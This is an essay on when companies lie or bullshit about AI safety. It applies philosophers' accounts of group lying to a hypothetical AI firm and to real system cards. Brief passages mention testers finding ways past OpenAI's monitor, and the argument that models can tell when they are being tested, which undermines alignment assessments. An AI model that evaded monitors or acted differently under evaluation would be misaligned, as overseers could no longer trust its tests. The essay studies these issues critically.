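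Marsili then imagines a similar case in which there is conclusive proof that Volkswagen's directors commissioned the device that cheated the emissions tests. The company's lawyers have discovered that nobody can be convicted as long as Volkswagen maintains that the board knew nothing, so the company issues statements denying that the board knew. It doesn't expect to convince the public or a jury, and only needs its denial on the record.

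Lackey tries to keep a weaker connection between lying and deception. For Lackey, a speaker intends to be deceptive if she intends either to make someone believe the claim or to conceal information from someone about whether it is true. This covers liars who have little hope of being believed, such as a suspect who denies everything to give the police nothing to work with. Lackey could say that Pete, too, is trying to conceal where he was.

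The philosopher Don Fallis objected that nobody can conceal information from people who already have it, and the police have the video. Marsili grants that Pete might irrationally hope to conceal it anyway. But if Pete were clear-headed and had no such hope, his denial would be just as much a lie.

Volkswagen's press statements present the board's ignorance as a fact, and journalists could fairly ask the company to back them up. That is a reason to treat Pete's denial as an assertion, rather than as something like a defendant's plea of "not guilty". The plea is a step in a legal procedure, so we don't usually accuse the defendant of lying if the jury convicts him.

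The dispute will rarely matter for what AI companies say about safety. The public usually can't check what a model can do, so a company that knowingly publishes a false claim about it will almost always hope that people believe the claim. The exception is a company that keeps repeating the claim, perhaps on legal advice, after everybody has learned the truth. Marsili's view seems preferable, since it would be odd if the claim stopped being a lie merely because the public had found out it was false.

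### When a company is unsure

A company can also deceive people about something on which it has no settled belief. Marsili imagines that, before the invasion of Iraq, the US National Security Council receives reports that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. More reliable evidence suggests that the reports are fabricated. The members agree that Iraq probably has no such weapons, but they can't be sure. Because they want to justify a war, they bury the contrary evidence and issue a memorandum stating that Iraq has the weapons. The Council has surely lied, even though no member believes outright that the statement is false.

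One way to deal with such cases is to say that a group lies whenever it asserts something that it doesn't believe to be true. Marsili thinks this covers too much, because it would also apply to a company that never checked its claim and had no view either way. The fault there is indifference to the truth, which many philosophers distinguish from lying. He proposes instead that a group is insincere if it is more confident that its claim is false than that it is true. (He later widens the rule so that it also covers a pledge that the group doesn't intend to keep.)

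This rule is easier to apply if a group's confidence depends on what its members think. As Lackey said in the symposium discussion, a group can then be uncertain simply because its members are. On a joint acceptance account, the members would presumably have to agree to be uncertain, and Lackey noted that they could do so to deceive. For example, a board whose directors were all sure that a product was dangerous could resolve that the question was still open.

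Marsili leaves open how to measure a group's confidence when its members disagree. He mentions a group in which 10 per cent of members are certain that a claim is true, 20 per cent think it likely true, 30 per cent are simply unsure, 25 per cent think it likely false and 15 per cent are certain that it is false. The obvious way to get a single figure is to score each view between 0 and 1 and take the average. With illustrative scores of 0.7 for "likely true" and 0.3 for "likely false", the sum looks like this:

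| View of the claim | Share of members | Score | Share × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly true | 10% | 1 | 0.100 |
| Likely true | 20% | 0.7 | 0.140 |
| Unsure | 30% | 0.5 | 0.150 |
| Likely false | 25% | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Certainly false | 15% | 0 | 0.000 |
| Whole group | 100% | | 0.465 |

The average is 0.465, so the group is slightly more confident that the claim is false than true. If it asserts the claim, it lies by Marsili's rule. But suppose the 15 per cent who are certain the claim is false have no authority over the matter, and so are not operative members. The average for everyone else is 0.465 divided by 0.85, or about 0.55, so by the same rule the statement is not a lie.

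The exact scores don't matter much. Whether "likely true" is 0.6 or 0.9, with "likely false" at 0.4 or 0.1 to match, the average for the whole group stays between 0.45 and 0.475. Without the certain disbelievers, it stays between 0.53 and 0.56.

The choice of method matters more. If we go by the median member, who is unsure, the group is evenly balanced and isn't lying. If we count the members on each side, 40 per cent lean towards thinking the claim is false and 30 per cent towards thinking it is true, which suggests the group is lying. Averaging isn't obviously the right method, particularly if some members understand the subject far better than others.

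Who counts as an operative member matters most, however. A company can't raise its confidence by voting, but it might be able to do so by reorganising. If the people who are certain that Larkfield's model is dangerous all work in weapons testing, the company could make the product team responsible for deciding what the model can do. On the figures above, a lie would then become a sincere statement without anyone changing their mind. For the rule to be useful, the company's own organisation chart can't be the only thing that determines whose confidence counts.

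Marsili's rule is also rather lenient towards confident statements. If Larkfield's confidence were 0.55, it would think there was a 45 per cent chance that its model could help build a weapon. It could still say flatly that the model cannot, and by this rule it wouldn't be lying. It would be at fault, because it couldn't back up the claim and would have given the public a badly wrong idea of how sure it was. A listener who learned the real figure might well call that a lie, and I would find it hard to say why she was mistaken.

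### When people in the company disagree

Larkfield's safety team might doubt a claim that its executives sincerely believe. Hormio has a proposal for cases like this, which she applies to highly organised groups that claim expertise in some field, such as companies, governments and universities. She calls it the narrative constraint, and says that an honest statement by such a group has to meet two conditions:

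- It doesn't conflict with the group's earlier statements, with what the group knows, or with the beliefs of the relevant operative subgroups, unless the group can give a coherent rationale for the conflict.
- If the matter falls within the group's expertise, the group formed its position in good faith, on the best available evidence.

A group can know something that most of its members don't. In Hormio's example, only three members of a fifty-person choir know the provisional dates of the autumn concerts, but the choir knows them, because booking concerts is those members' job and they keep the choir's leaders informed. The knowledge may even be in files that the right people can consult, but it has to be connected to the group's roles and ordinary lines of communication. If one of Larkfield's engineers noticed something alarming and wrote it only in her private diary, Larkfield wouldn't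 know it.

Hormio tests the constraint on an imaginary fossil fuel company whose scientists have confirmed in an internal report that climate science is sound and the dangers serious. The directors sincerely reject the report because they regard climate change as a socialist ploy to regulate markets. The company publishes an advertisement claiming that climate science is poorly understood. If the directors are the operative members, the company seems to be saying what it believes.

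Hormio argues that the company is lying, because different members determine what it believes on different questions. The scientists determine its belief about whether climate science is reliable, and the directors determine its view of what it should do in response. So the company believes that the science is reliable, and its advertisement conflicts with that belief. The directors could have honestly published an advertisement that accepted the science but argued that immediate action would cost too much. They could also have contradicted their scientists if they had had another reliable source, but hiring a consultancy to produce the answer they wanted would fail the good-faith condition.

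This is a good reply to a company that tries to choose its beliefs by choosing its operative members. Those members are the people whose job is to find out the answer, and a company that gives the job to people without the necessary skills isn't inquiring in good faith. Larkfield would clearly be doing this if it moved responsibility for the weapons tests to its product team.

Hormio's real-world example is less convincing. In 2019 the new head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, a former coal lobbyist, said that climate change was not the top environmental crisis. This conflicted with years of reports by the agency's scientists, and Hormio concludes that the agency lied, whatever its head personally believed. But ranking environmental problems is partly a matter of priorities, and by her own division of labour the head of an agency might be an operative member for that question. The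 verdict would be much clearer if he had denied the scientists' findings.

Hormio accepts that lying involves deception, but in the agency's case she locates the deception in the conflict between its statement and what it knew. Carelessness can produce the same conflict, so the conflict alone doesn't show an intention to deceive. She suggests telling carelessness from deception by how wide the gap is between what the group knew and what it said, and by how often it repeats the claim. She adds that new organisations sometimes contradict themselves because they haven't yet worked out what they think. By this standard, Kevin Weil's post about the Erdős problems, which he deleted after Bloom's correction, looks much more like a mistake than does a claim that a company keeps in its advertising for years.

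Now suppose that Larkfield's safety team tells the executives in a memo that it thinks the weapons tests were too easy and the model could probably help a trained chemist. The executives read it, sincerely conclude that the team is being overcautious, and approve a system card containing the sentence "It cannot help build a weapon."

On a joint acceptance account, the executives have settled what Larkfield believes, so Larkfield isn't lying. Lackey's account gives the same result if only the executives are operative members. On Hormio's account, the team is operative on what the model can do and the executives are operative on whether to release it, so the sentence conflicts with what Larkfield believes. The memo reached the executives through the proper channels, and "they are always overcautious" is a weak rationale unless the executives can show where the tests or the team's reasoning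 went wrong.

Hormio's account seems the best here. A reader of a system card expects to learn what the people who tested the model concluded, and would be surprised to hear that the company had ignored them. But a company need not always defer to its safety team. If an outside laboratory ran harder tests and the model failed to help, Larkfield could reasonably rely on those results, provided it hadn't picked the laboratory because it gave reassuring answers. The honest course would then be to publish its reason for preferring those results.

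Whether Larkfield lied also depends on how strongly the team doubts the claim. In this example the team thinks the claim is probably false, so by Marsili's rule Larkfield lied if the team's confidence counts as the company's. If the team thought there was only a one in five chance that the model could help, Larkfield would not be lying by that rule. But its flat "cannot" would still conflict with what the team believed, and so would fail Hormio's first condition for honesty.

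### When the speaker doesn't know

Hyska raises a problem about companies whose spokespersons know less than their directors. A reporter asks a drug company's spokeswoman whether its slow-release opioid pill is safe when crushed. She has authority to discuss the subject but doesn't know the company's view and has no time to ask, so she guesses and answers that it is. But the vast majority of the board believe it isn't, because confidential tests have shown that crushing the pill removes the slow release and raises the risk of overdose and addiction.

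On Lackey's view, the company has asserted something that it believes is false. But it hasn't lied unless it also intended to be deceptive, and on several leading accounts a group intends something only if its members have some such intention themselves. Here the directors don't know that the spokeswoman is speaking, so on those accounts it seems the company hasn't lied. That may be an acceptable result, since she made an honest guess.

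In Hyska's next version of the story, one executive has deliberately kept the spokeswoman ignorant and the directors unaware of her statement, so that nobody could say the company meant to deceive the public. This looks like exactly the kind of evasion Lackey wants to prevent. But if a group's intentions depend on what its members generally intend, the company did not intend to deceive anyone.

Lackey could avoid this by saying that a company can intend something that few or none of its members are aware of. Some philosophers hold that a group has an intention if its system as a whole works the way an intention would. But Lackey treats believing differently from speaking because nobody can believe something on another person's behalf, and nobody can intend something on another person's behalf either. So she has to give up either this reason or the verdict that the scheming executive's company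 lied.

Ordinary people may be less troubled by group intentions than philosophers are. In experiments on the side effects of group actions, participants were more willing to blame a group for bad effects than to praise it for good ones. Whether an effect was good or bad also influenced whether they thought the group intended it, and they didn't seem to be considering only each member's intentions. These experiments were about intention and blame rather than lying, so they don't show what people would say about Hyska's drug company. But they suggest that most people would not find it absurd to say the company meant to mislead the public.

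Marsili's definition avoids Hyska's dilemma because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. Combined with Lackey's account of belief, it implies that the scheming executive's company lied. Unfortunately, it also implies that the company in the original story lied, although its spokeswoman was doing her best and nobody planned anything. Hormio's approach is more flexible, because she allows for inept spokespersons and misunderstandings and reserves "lie" for statements made by knowingly setting aside what the group knows. The scheming executive did know the truth, and arranged for the spokeswoman not to know it.

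In the original case, once the directors have read the spokeswoman's answer in the newspapers, they can correct it. If they let the company repeat it, the company can no longer plead ignorance. Hyska describes a possible exception. Each director might have seen the test results but assume that the others haven't, and so think that the rest of the board believes the pill is safe. On Lackey's account, the company believes that the pill is dangerous, but it may also believe that it believes the pill is safe. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It could happen at Larkfield if each executive had private doubts about the model and took the others' silence for confidence.

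Not everyone would say the company has the belief in such a case. In *Group Belief*, Shokri proposes that a group believes something only if a large enough majority of its members believe it on grounds connected with the group, and also believe that most of the others do. On that view, the directors' private knowledge wouldn't amount to a company belief. This fits the idea that a company's beliefs should be able to guide what it does, but it would be unfortunate for patients if the directors escaped the charge of lying because they had never discussed the tests with each other.

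Liam Kofi Bright doubts that sincerity should matter so much. In his contribution to the symposium with Lackey, he imagines a company whose way of forming its views is bound to produce bad results. The trickster Anansi then makes its members sincerely believe those results. Bright thinks the company is as much at fault as before, because the fault lies in how it reached its view. To reduce the harm from corporate misinformation, he argues, we should insist that companies follow good procedures whether or not they believe the results.

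Susanne Burri replied that lies still matter in their own right, because a liar also acts with malice. A company that lies pretends to have weighed the evidence properly, and so may persuade people that there is reasonable disagreement when there isn't. Bright's standard would be easier to apply to Larkfield, since outsiders can more easily examine how a company tested its model than find out what its executives thought. But if we used only that standard, we would have no separate word for what Larkfield did if it tested the model well, found that the model could help build a weapon, and said that it couldn't.

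## What if a company does not care whether its claim is true?

Suppose Larkfield's press office wanted something reassuring about weapons the day before a launch, so the company announced "It cannot help build a weapon" without anyone considering whether that was true. Larkfield is answerable for the claim. It hasn't lied by Marsili's confidence test, since it has no view either way, but it has bullshitted in Harry Frankfurt's sense.

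### Speaking without concern for the truth

In *On bullshit*, Frankfurt (1988) compares a bullshitter with a liar. A liar has to think he knows the truth, because he is trying to lead people away from it. A bullshitter doesn't care whether his statements are true and picks whichever ones suit his purpose. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July speaker who goes on about how the Founding Fathers, under divine guidance, created a new beginning for mankind. The speaker doesn't much mind what his audience thinks about the Founding Fathers. He wants people to see him as a patriot with deep thoughts and a sense of history, and he hides from them that he isn't really trying to describe the country.

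A bullshitter may happen to be right. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing and is objectionable because of how it was made. If Larkfield's model turns out to be useless to weapon builders, the press office's sentence was true, but Larkfield still let readers think somebody had found this out.

Bullshit can also take a lot of work. Frankfurt thinks advertising, public relations and politics are full of bullshit, and that people in those fields use market research and opinion polls to get every word exactly right. A company might try out a safety slogan on a dozen focus groups without showing it to the people who tested the model.

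Philosophers have since disputed most of the details. Fisher (2024) lists four conditions that Frankfurt seems to set for bullshitting: the speaker doesn't care whether what she says is true, doesn't care what her audience believes, intends to hide that she is bullshitting, and isn't lying. Critics have offered counterexamples to each. The second condition fits companies badly, since Larkfield's press office cares very much that customers believe the model is safe and is indifferent only to whether they are right.

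Some philosophers instead define bullshitting as speaking without adequate evidence. That definition would also cover a Larkfield engineer who sincerely trusts a test that is too easy. She has misjudged the evidence, but she looked at it and would have said something else if the result had been bad. It seems better to keep the word for speakers who would have said the same thing regardless of the evidence.

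### The oil dispersants

Lackey applies Frankfurt's idea to groups with an example about the oil company BP. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, BP sprayed chemical dispersants to break up the oil, and environmental groups complained that they were toxic. In the example, as Marsili retells it, BP's executives agree to reply that the dispersants are safe, and the company announces this through the media. The executives don't know whether this is true and have never tried to find out. They want to protect BP's finances and reputation.

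This is a philosopher's illustration, not a finding about what BP's executives knew. *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, rightly makes only a conditional claim about a related charge: if BP really did lie about the dispersants, it must have believed they were unsafe.

A joint acceptance account would count the claim as BP's belief, as it did with the Philip Morris directors' claim about smoking, and Lackey raises the same objection in her Oxford University Press article. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) takes the more relaxed view that there may be several useful notions of group belief, only one of which has to make sense of group lies. For example, the executives' agreement might help us predict what BP would do next, even if it couldn't show whether BP had been honest with the public.

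Marsili rejects a weaker test, on which a group lies whenever it doesn't believe what it asserts. BP's statement would be a lie by that test, but the test doesn't distinguish BP from a company whose scientists have told its executives that the dispersants are poisonous. Those executives are hiding a danger they know about, while the executives in Lackey's example are hiding only their ignorance.

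The ignorant executives may have acted just as badly as liars. Frankfurt observes that people tend to forgive bullshit more readily than lies, and leaves the reader to work out why. He quotes a character in an Eric Ambler novel whose father taught him never to tell a lie when he could bullshit his way through. Following this advice would benefit a company if people punished only lies. An executive who suspects that a test will bring bad news could cancel it and then truthfully say that she never knew. Her ignorance wouldn't help anyone the product harmed, which is one reason some laws require companies to have reasonable grounds for a claim before making it.

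Whether a company lied or bullshitted affects what should happen next. A company that lied has evidence of the truth in its files, and a court may be able to make it open them. A company that bullshitted, making a claim without caring whether it was true, has no such evidence, so somebody has to run the tests. Frankfurt calls bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying for a related reason. A liar keeps track of the facts in order to hide them, but people who get used to saying whatever suits them may lose the habit of paying attention to the facts. A company can lose that habit by not replacing the people who did its testing.

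### How an organisation can be indifferent

It is hard to show that a company doesn't care about the truth. Christensen, Kärreman and Rasche (2019), in *Bullshit and Organization Studies*, object that Frankfurt's account depends on the speaker's intentions, which listeners often have to guess and speakers may not know. People can also pass on bullshit honestly, because their jobs require them to talk a certain way. Everyone at Larkfield might care about the truth and assume somebody else had checked the claim.

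It therefore makes more sense to look for a company's indifference in how it produced the statement. At Larkfield, this might have happened in several ways:

- Nobody had the job of checking. The press office wrote the sentence, and the approval process didn't include the testers.
- Somebody avoided a check. A manager cancelled a trial with professional chemists because a bad result would have delayed the launch.
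- The results couldn't have changed the statement. The testers did their work, but the executives had already settled the wording and would have published it whatever the testers found.

Cancelling the trial comes closest to lying. People often avoid a test because they think they know the result, and if the managers thought the model could probably help build a weapon, Larkfield's claim was a lie under the confidence test. Settling the wording in advance is the hardest to detect, because Larkfield can publish pages of genuine results next to a sentence that never depended on them. Readers can rely on the results if they are sound, but the sentence adds nothing to them.

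A group can also take evidence seriously and still publish a claim that the evidence didn't settle. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* describes a group that has to predict the winner of a horse race. Most members think Cisco is most likely to win and Whiskey is very unlikely to, a minority think the opposite, and everyone ranks Jasper second. With no time to argue before the race, they agree on Jasper. Larkfield's testers could do something similar on the night before a launch. If most of them thought the model would give a chemist substantial help and the rest thought it would give none, they might settle on "limited help". This wouldn't be bullshit, since different results would have produced a different compromise. But readers would think the testers had found that the help was limited, when none of them believed that.

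Some kinds of corporate talk encourage bullshit. Christensen and colleagues point out that managers have to describe a future nobody understands to employees and investors who expect them to sound confident. The brewer Carlsberg, for example, set itself the goal of reducing irresponsible drinking to zero. A manager who admitted to setting such a goal without fully understanding the problem might be more credible, but would risk discouraging everyone. Such ambitious talk can do some good, because employees and campaigners can later hold the company to it. McCarthy, Hannah and colleagues, in *Confronting indifference toward truth*, add that organisations in trouble are especially prone to bullshit, because their managers tend to make things up as they go along.

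Christensen and colleagues also discuss the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we should examine the text instead of the speaker. One sign of bullshit is that we can negate it or swap its terms without making it less plausible. If Larkfield's website says that safety is at the heart of innovation, it would sound just as good if it said that innovation is at the heart of safety, and no test result could count against either claim.

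Employees often recognise bullshit and let it pass, out of fear, politeness or uncertainty about whether their colleagues see it too. Sometimes they stop noticing it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's routine talk of "acceptable risk" had changed how people there assessed danger, and that the words no longer alerted anyone to it. She rejected the theory that amoral managers had deliberately broken the rules. The phrase "below the threshold" could change how people at an AI company assess danger in the same way, if they kept repeating it after they had forgotten why the threshold was there.

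### Do the published tests support the reassurance?

Outsiders rarely know who approved a sentence in a system card, but they can ask whether the published results support it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should disclose about its tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available. The comparison is limited to benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) for chemical and biological risks. Two of the researchers scored most of the benchmarks independently, and the companies' safety teams had a chance to object.

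Each report disclosed some useful details that the others left out, but seven of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison were not even partly met by any of the three. In particular, no company specified concretely what result would have shown its conclusion to be wrong. Readers need to know this to tell whether the results could have changed the statement. A company may have had such a result in mind without publishing it, so the omission doesn't show that the company was indifferent to whether its claim was true.

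The missing details can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat them on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though on one test the experts had faced a harder version. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on a virology test. The test's developer, SecureBio, later published a harder format, on which o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent. OpenAI had said which format it used, but a reader could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

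AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, from June 2025, is less systematic because it is one author's reading of reports by the same three companies. OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It reported four tests, and o3 scored close to the maximum on one and matched or beat experts on the others. AI Lab Watch complained that OpenAI never explained why these results put the model just short of the danger level rather than past it. It also found that Anthropic hadn't explained how it determined that Claude Sonnet 4 fell below the company's threshold for biological weapons.

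AI Lab Watch also argued that companies often fail to get the best performance out of their models, and so underestimate them. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Meta's model still lacked dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was true, although its tests hadn't established it. Meta may simply have tested its model poorly. Google DeepMind at first allowed its model only one attempt at each task in a test of AI research. It later recalculated the score, which rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. By replacing a reassuring figure with a worrying one, the company acted as if the truth mattered.

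The scores companies report seem mostly reliable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested leading models from 2023 to 2025 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found that most developers' reported scores were close to its own. GPQA measures general ability, on which companies want to do well, so this is only indirect evidence about tests for danger. But it suggests that readers should worry more about the conclusions companies draw from scores than about invented scores.

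According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a follow-up to the June 2025 post, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have also changed their conclusions, and now say that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. This counts against the suspicion that they would have called their models harmless whatever they found. It also means that their reassurances now depend on whether their safeguards work.

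A similar dispute concerns alignment assessments, which test whether a model might pursue aims its developer didn't intend. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that companies overstate the reliability of these assessments in their system cards, partly because models can probably tell when they are being tested. It acknowledges that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, broadly agrees with the companies that the assessments are reliable, though with more uncertainty.

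None of this shows that any company was bullshitting. Companies could considerably reduce the suspicion by announcing before a test what result would change their minds. AI Lab Watch thinks this should be easy.

### Are the warnings a strategy?

Kayser-Bril (2026) criticises AI companies' warnings in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch. The article compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953. The tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI companies, Kayser-Bril argues, talk about catastrophes that might happen one day, such as the end of civilisation. In Kayser-Bril's view, this makes present harms like discrimination and deepfakes seem small, and suggests that only the companies can control what they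 have made.

Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models in March 2023, but none of them paused. He says earlier government documents on the risks of AI didn't mention the collapse of society. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the executives' language about existential risk and praising the American companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. He doubts that the executives needed a secret plan, and thinks it more likely that they saw how powerful the story was and kept telling it. He also says they rely more on images from films like *The Terminator* than on facts. If he is right, they are close to being bullshitters in Frankfurt's sense, because they repeat the warnings for their effect.

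One reply is that the warnings are older than the products. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that would surpass human intelligence and raised the problem of controlling them. In early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI and more than seven years before it released ChatGPT, Sam Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. So the executives didn't invent the idea to weaken the AI Act, though they could still have found new uses for a belief they already held.

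Researchers with no AI model to sell have given similar warnings. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed the same statement about the risk of extinction from AI as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. This makes it hard to dismiss the warnings as an industry invention, though it doesn't prove them right. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought the fears badly exaggerated. He worked for Meta, so people who judge claims by the speaker's employer would have reason to discount his view too.

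The failed pause is weaker evidence than it looks. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hadn't signed the March letter, so they didn't break their word by carrying on. Musk signed it and launched his own AI company the same year, but someone can sincerely think that everyone should stop and that stopping alone is pointless. That belief is convenient for an executive, but it may also be true.

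Kayser-Bril could be right that the warnings are a diversion even if the executives believe every one of them, because a company chooses which of its beliefs to publicise. If Larkfield talks to legislators about extinction to avoid discussing how its model treats job applicants, it may be sincere about extinction and still mislead them about what most needs their attention. The remedy is to make Larkfield answer questions about job applicants, which it can do without withdrawing anything it said about extinction.

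### Self-serving claims

A locksmith who says your front door lock is easy to pick stands to gain if you believe her. She may also be right, and she may have told you because she was worried about you. You can ask her to show you. Her financial interest explains why she might say it if it were false, but you can't tell from it whether she believes the claim or how good her evidence is.

A speaker's word is less informative when she has an interest in what she claims. How much less depends on how readily she would have said the same thing if it were false. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that Larkfield's new model is dangerous, and Larkfield then warns that it is. If Larkfield gives this warning about 90 per cent of its dangerous models and 90 per cent of its harmless ones, the chance is still 20 per cent. If it warns about 90 per cent of its dangerous models but only 30 per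 cent of its harmless ones, the chance rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43 per cent. In the second case Larkfield still raises many false alarms, perhaps because they make its products sound powerful, but its warning is useful evidence.

A company can gain from making a claim that is true. Larkfield can profit from calling its model safe, because customers want safe products, and from calling it dangerous, because that makes the model sound impressive and the company responsible. If profit proved a claim false, the model would be neither dangerous nor safe. It is better to ask Larkfield how it knows, a question the locksmith can answer on the doorstep.

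## Is an announced planning assumption an assertion?

If someone asks Larkfield how it knows that its new model is dangerous, the company may reply that it doesn't know and is only planning as if the model were. Real AI companies now often say this about their own models. Critics can usually still challenge such a reply, because a company that announces a planning assumption usually asserts several other things in the process. It is answerable for those even if it hasn't asserted the assumption itself.

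### "Even though we cannot be certain"

GPT-5.3-Codex is an OpenAI model that writes software and can work through long tasks on its own. When OpenAI released it in February 2026, the company had to say whether the model had reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model reaches that threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI announced in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating the model as High "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities".

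The announcement and the explanation around it involve four propositions, and OpenAI is not committed to all of them in the same way:

- OpenAI hasn't been able to rule out that the model is High. It asserts this, with test results as its grounds.
- OpenAI is acting on the supposition that the model is High. It asserts this too, and outsiders can partly check it.
- The safeguards that go with High will apply. This is an undertaking.
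- The model is High. OpenAI doesn't assert this.

OpenAI gives fairly detailed grounds for saying that it can't rule out High. Its staff studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that every one had required three skills: finding advanced vulnerabilities, automating an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently enough to attack on a large scale or avoid discovery. They chose a test for each skill and set a pass mark, which OpenAI calls a canary threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. In the test that simulates a network for the model to break into, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

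According to OpenAI, a High model would have to pass all three tests, but a model could pass them without being High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated networks have no defenders to notice and interrupt an intruder. "Cannot rule out" is therefore about the strongest claim these results support. Other results were evidence against a High rating. The model failed a scenario in which it had to evade detection, and it solved none of the multi-stage attacks that the security firm Irregular gave it to plan and carry out. Critics could use the published results to argue either that OpenAI exaggerated the danger or that it understated it.

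OpenAI also said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High. This is a claim about OpenAI's own knowledge, and such claims can be false. Suppose Larkfield's testers had proved that its model could help build a weapon, and Larkfield announced that it was taking precautions because it couldn't be certain. That statement would be a lie, even though the precautions were right. A company might be tempted to lie in this way because it is more comfortable to say that it is being careful than that it has built something dangerous.

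OpenAI's claim to be treating the model as High is about conduct, so people can compare it with what the company does. OpenAI described two-stage scanning of conversations, penalties that build up against an account, and identity checks for customers who often ask for risky help. Customers will run into some of these when they use the product. Outsiders will find it much harder to learn whether OpenAI's managers reasoned from the same premise when deciding how staff could use the model. As Bratman pointed out, someone can reasonably accept a proposition in one context and not in another, so a company that says it is treating a model as High ought to say for which purposes. OpenAI partly did this by writing that safeguards for internal use were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, though not everyone reads its framework that way.

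OpenAI's commitment to apply safeguards depends on a further assertion, that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI said it believed it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk that attackers would discover new ways around them. If the model really is High, this claim matters more to a hospital or a bank than OpenAI's doubts about the threshold, because the safeguards keep criminals from using the model's abilities. But OpenAI also published evidence that casts some doubt on the claim. Testers it had asked to attack one of its monitors found six techniques that consistently got past it, and the UK's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI replied that such techniques are hard to discover, that it could still detect the people who used them, and that it would fix any that became public. Those may be good reasons, but OpenAI has to be ready to defend them, and it can't say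 that it was only assuming the safeguards would work.

If a journalist asks whether GPT-5.3-Codex has High capability on cybersecurity, OpenAI can answer "We don't know" without going back on anything it has said. OpenAI does make definite claims when it thinks it can. In that model's system card, it said it could rule out High for AI self-improvement, and in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), it said that an earlier model "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity". If that earlier model turns out to have been High, OpenAI made a false assertion, whereas if GPT-5.3-Codex turns out not to be High, OpenAI only took unnecessary precautions.

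The February card isn't perfectly consistent about this. In a passage on penalties, OpenAI warned that some users could lose access to "High cyber capability models", as though it had determined their capability level. This is probably shorthand, and a reader who has seen the careful sentence will take it that way. But if a company repeats such shorthand for long enough, outsiders and new employees may come to think the assumption is an established fact.

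### Other companies, other assumptions

*Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, December 2025) announced that the company was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" in cybersecurity. This was again an assertion about OpenAI's own conduct. But the assumption was only that each new model *could* reach High, and OpenAI seems to have believed more than that. Its models' scores in hacking contests had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November, and it said it expected the trend to continue. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, it had already predicted that models would cross the threshold "in the near future". The words "as though" made High capability sound like a remote possibility, when OpenAI was preparing for something it expected.

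GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High, but this didn't make the December statement false, because OpenAI hadn't said that every model would reach that level. The news site Axios had reported the statement under the headline *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. This was nearly fair as an account of OpenAI's forecast but wrong about the planning assumption, since planning for something doesn't imply that it is likely. The article quoted both sentences, so a careful reader could tell the forecast from the assumption, but many people read only headlines.

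Anthropic made a more guarded announcement in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections. Its policy requires these when a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections but couldn't rule it out. Outside testers had told the company that the model's performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

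Anthropic had decided to use the protections before it had these results. After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, it resolved to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary, partly so that it could practise. It may not have needed a planning assumption at all, just as a driver can fasten her seat belt without supposing that she will crash. OpenAI said what it was treating its model as, while Anthropic mostly said that it was applying the protections and why they might turn out to be unnecessary.

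Anthropic is therefore answerable for fewer claims, but it still made several. It asserted that the new safeguards were in place, including more than 100 security controls, and that Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on important tests. It also stated without qualification that Opus 4 did not need the stricter protections of ASL-4. Anthropic said that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. Its policy requires a higher standard both when a model crosses a threshold and when the company hasn't yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. This rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, but it also means that nobody can infer from the protections what Anthropic thinks the model can do. NBC DFW reported that the measures were a precaution and that Anthropic hadn't decided whether the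 model had crossed the threshold.

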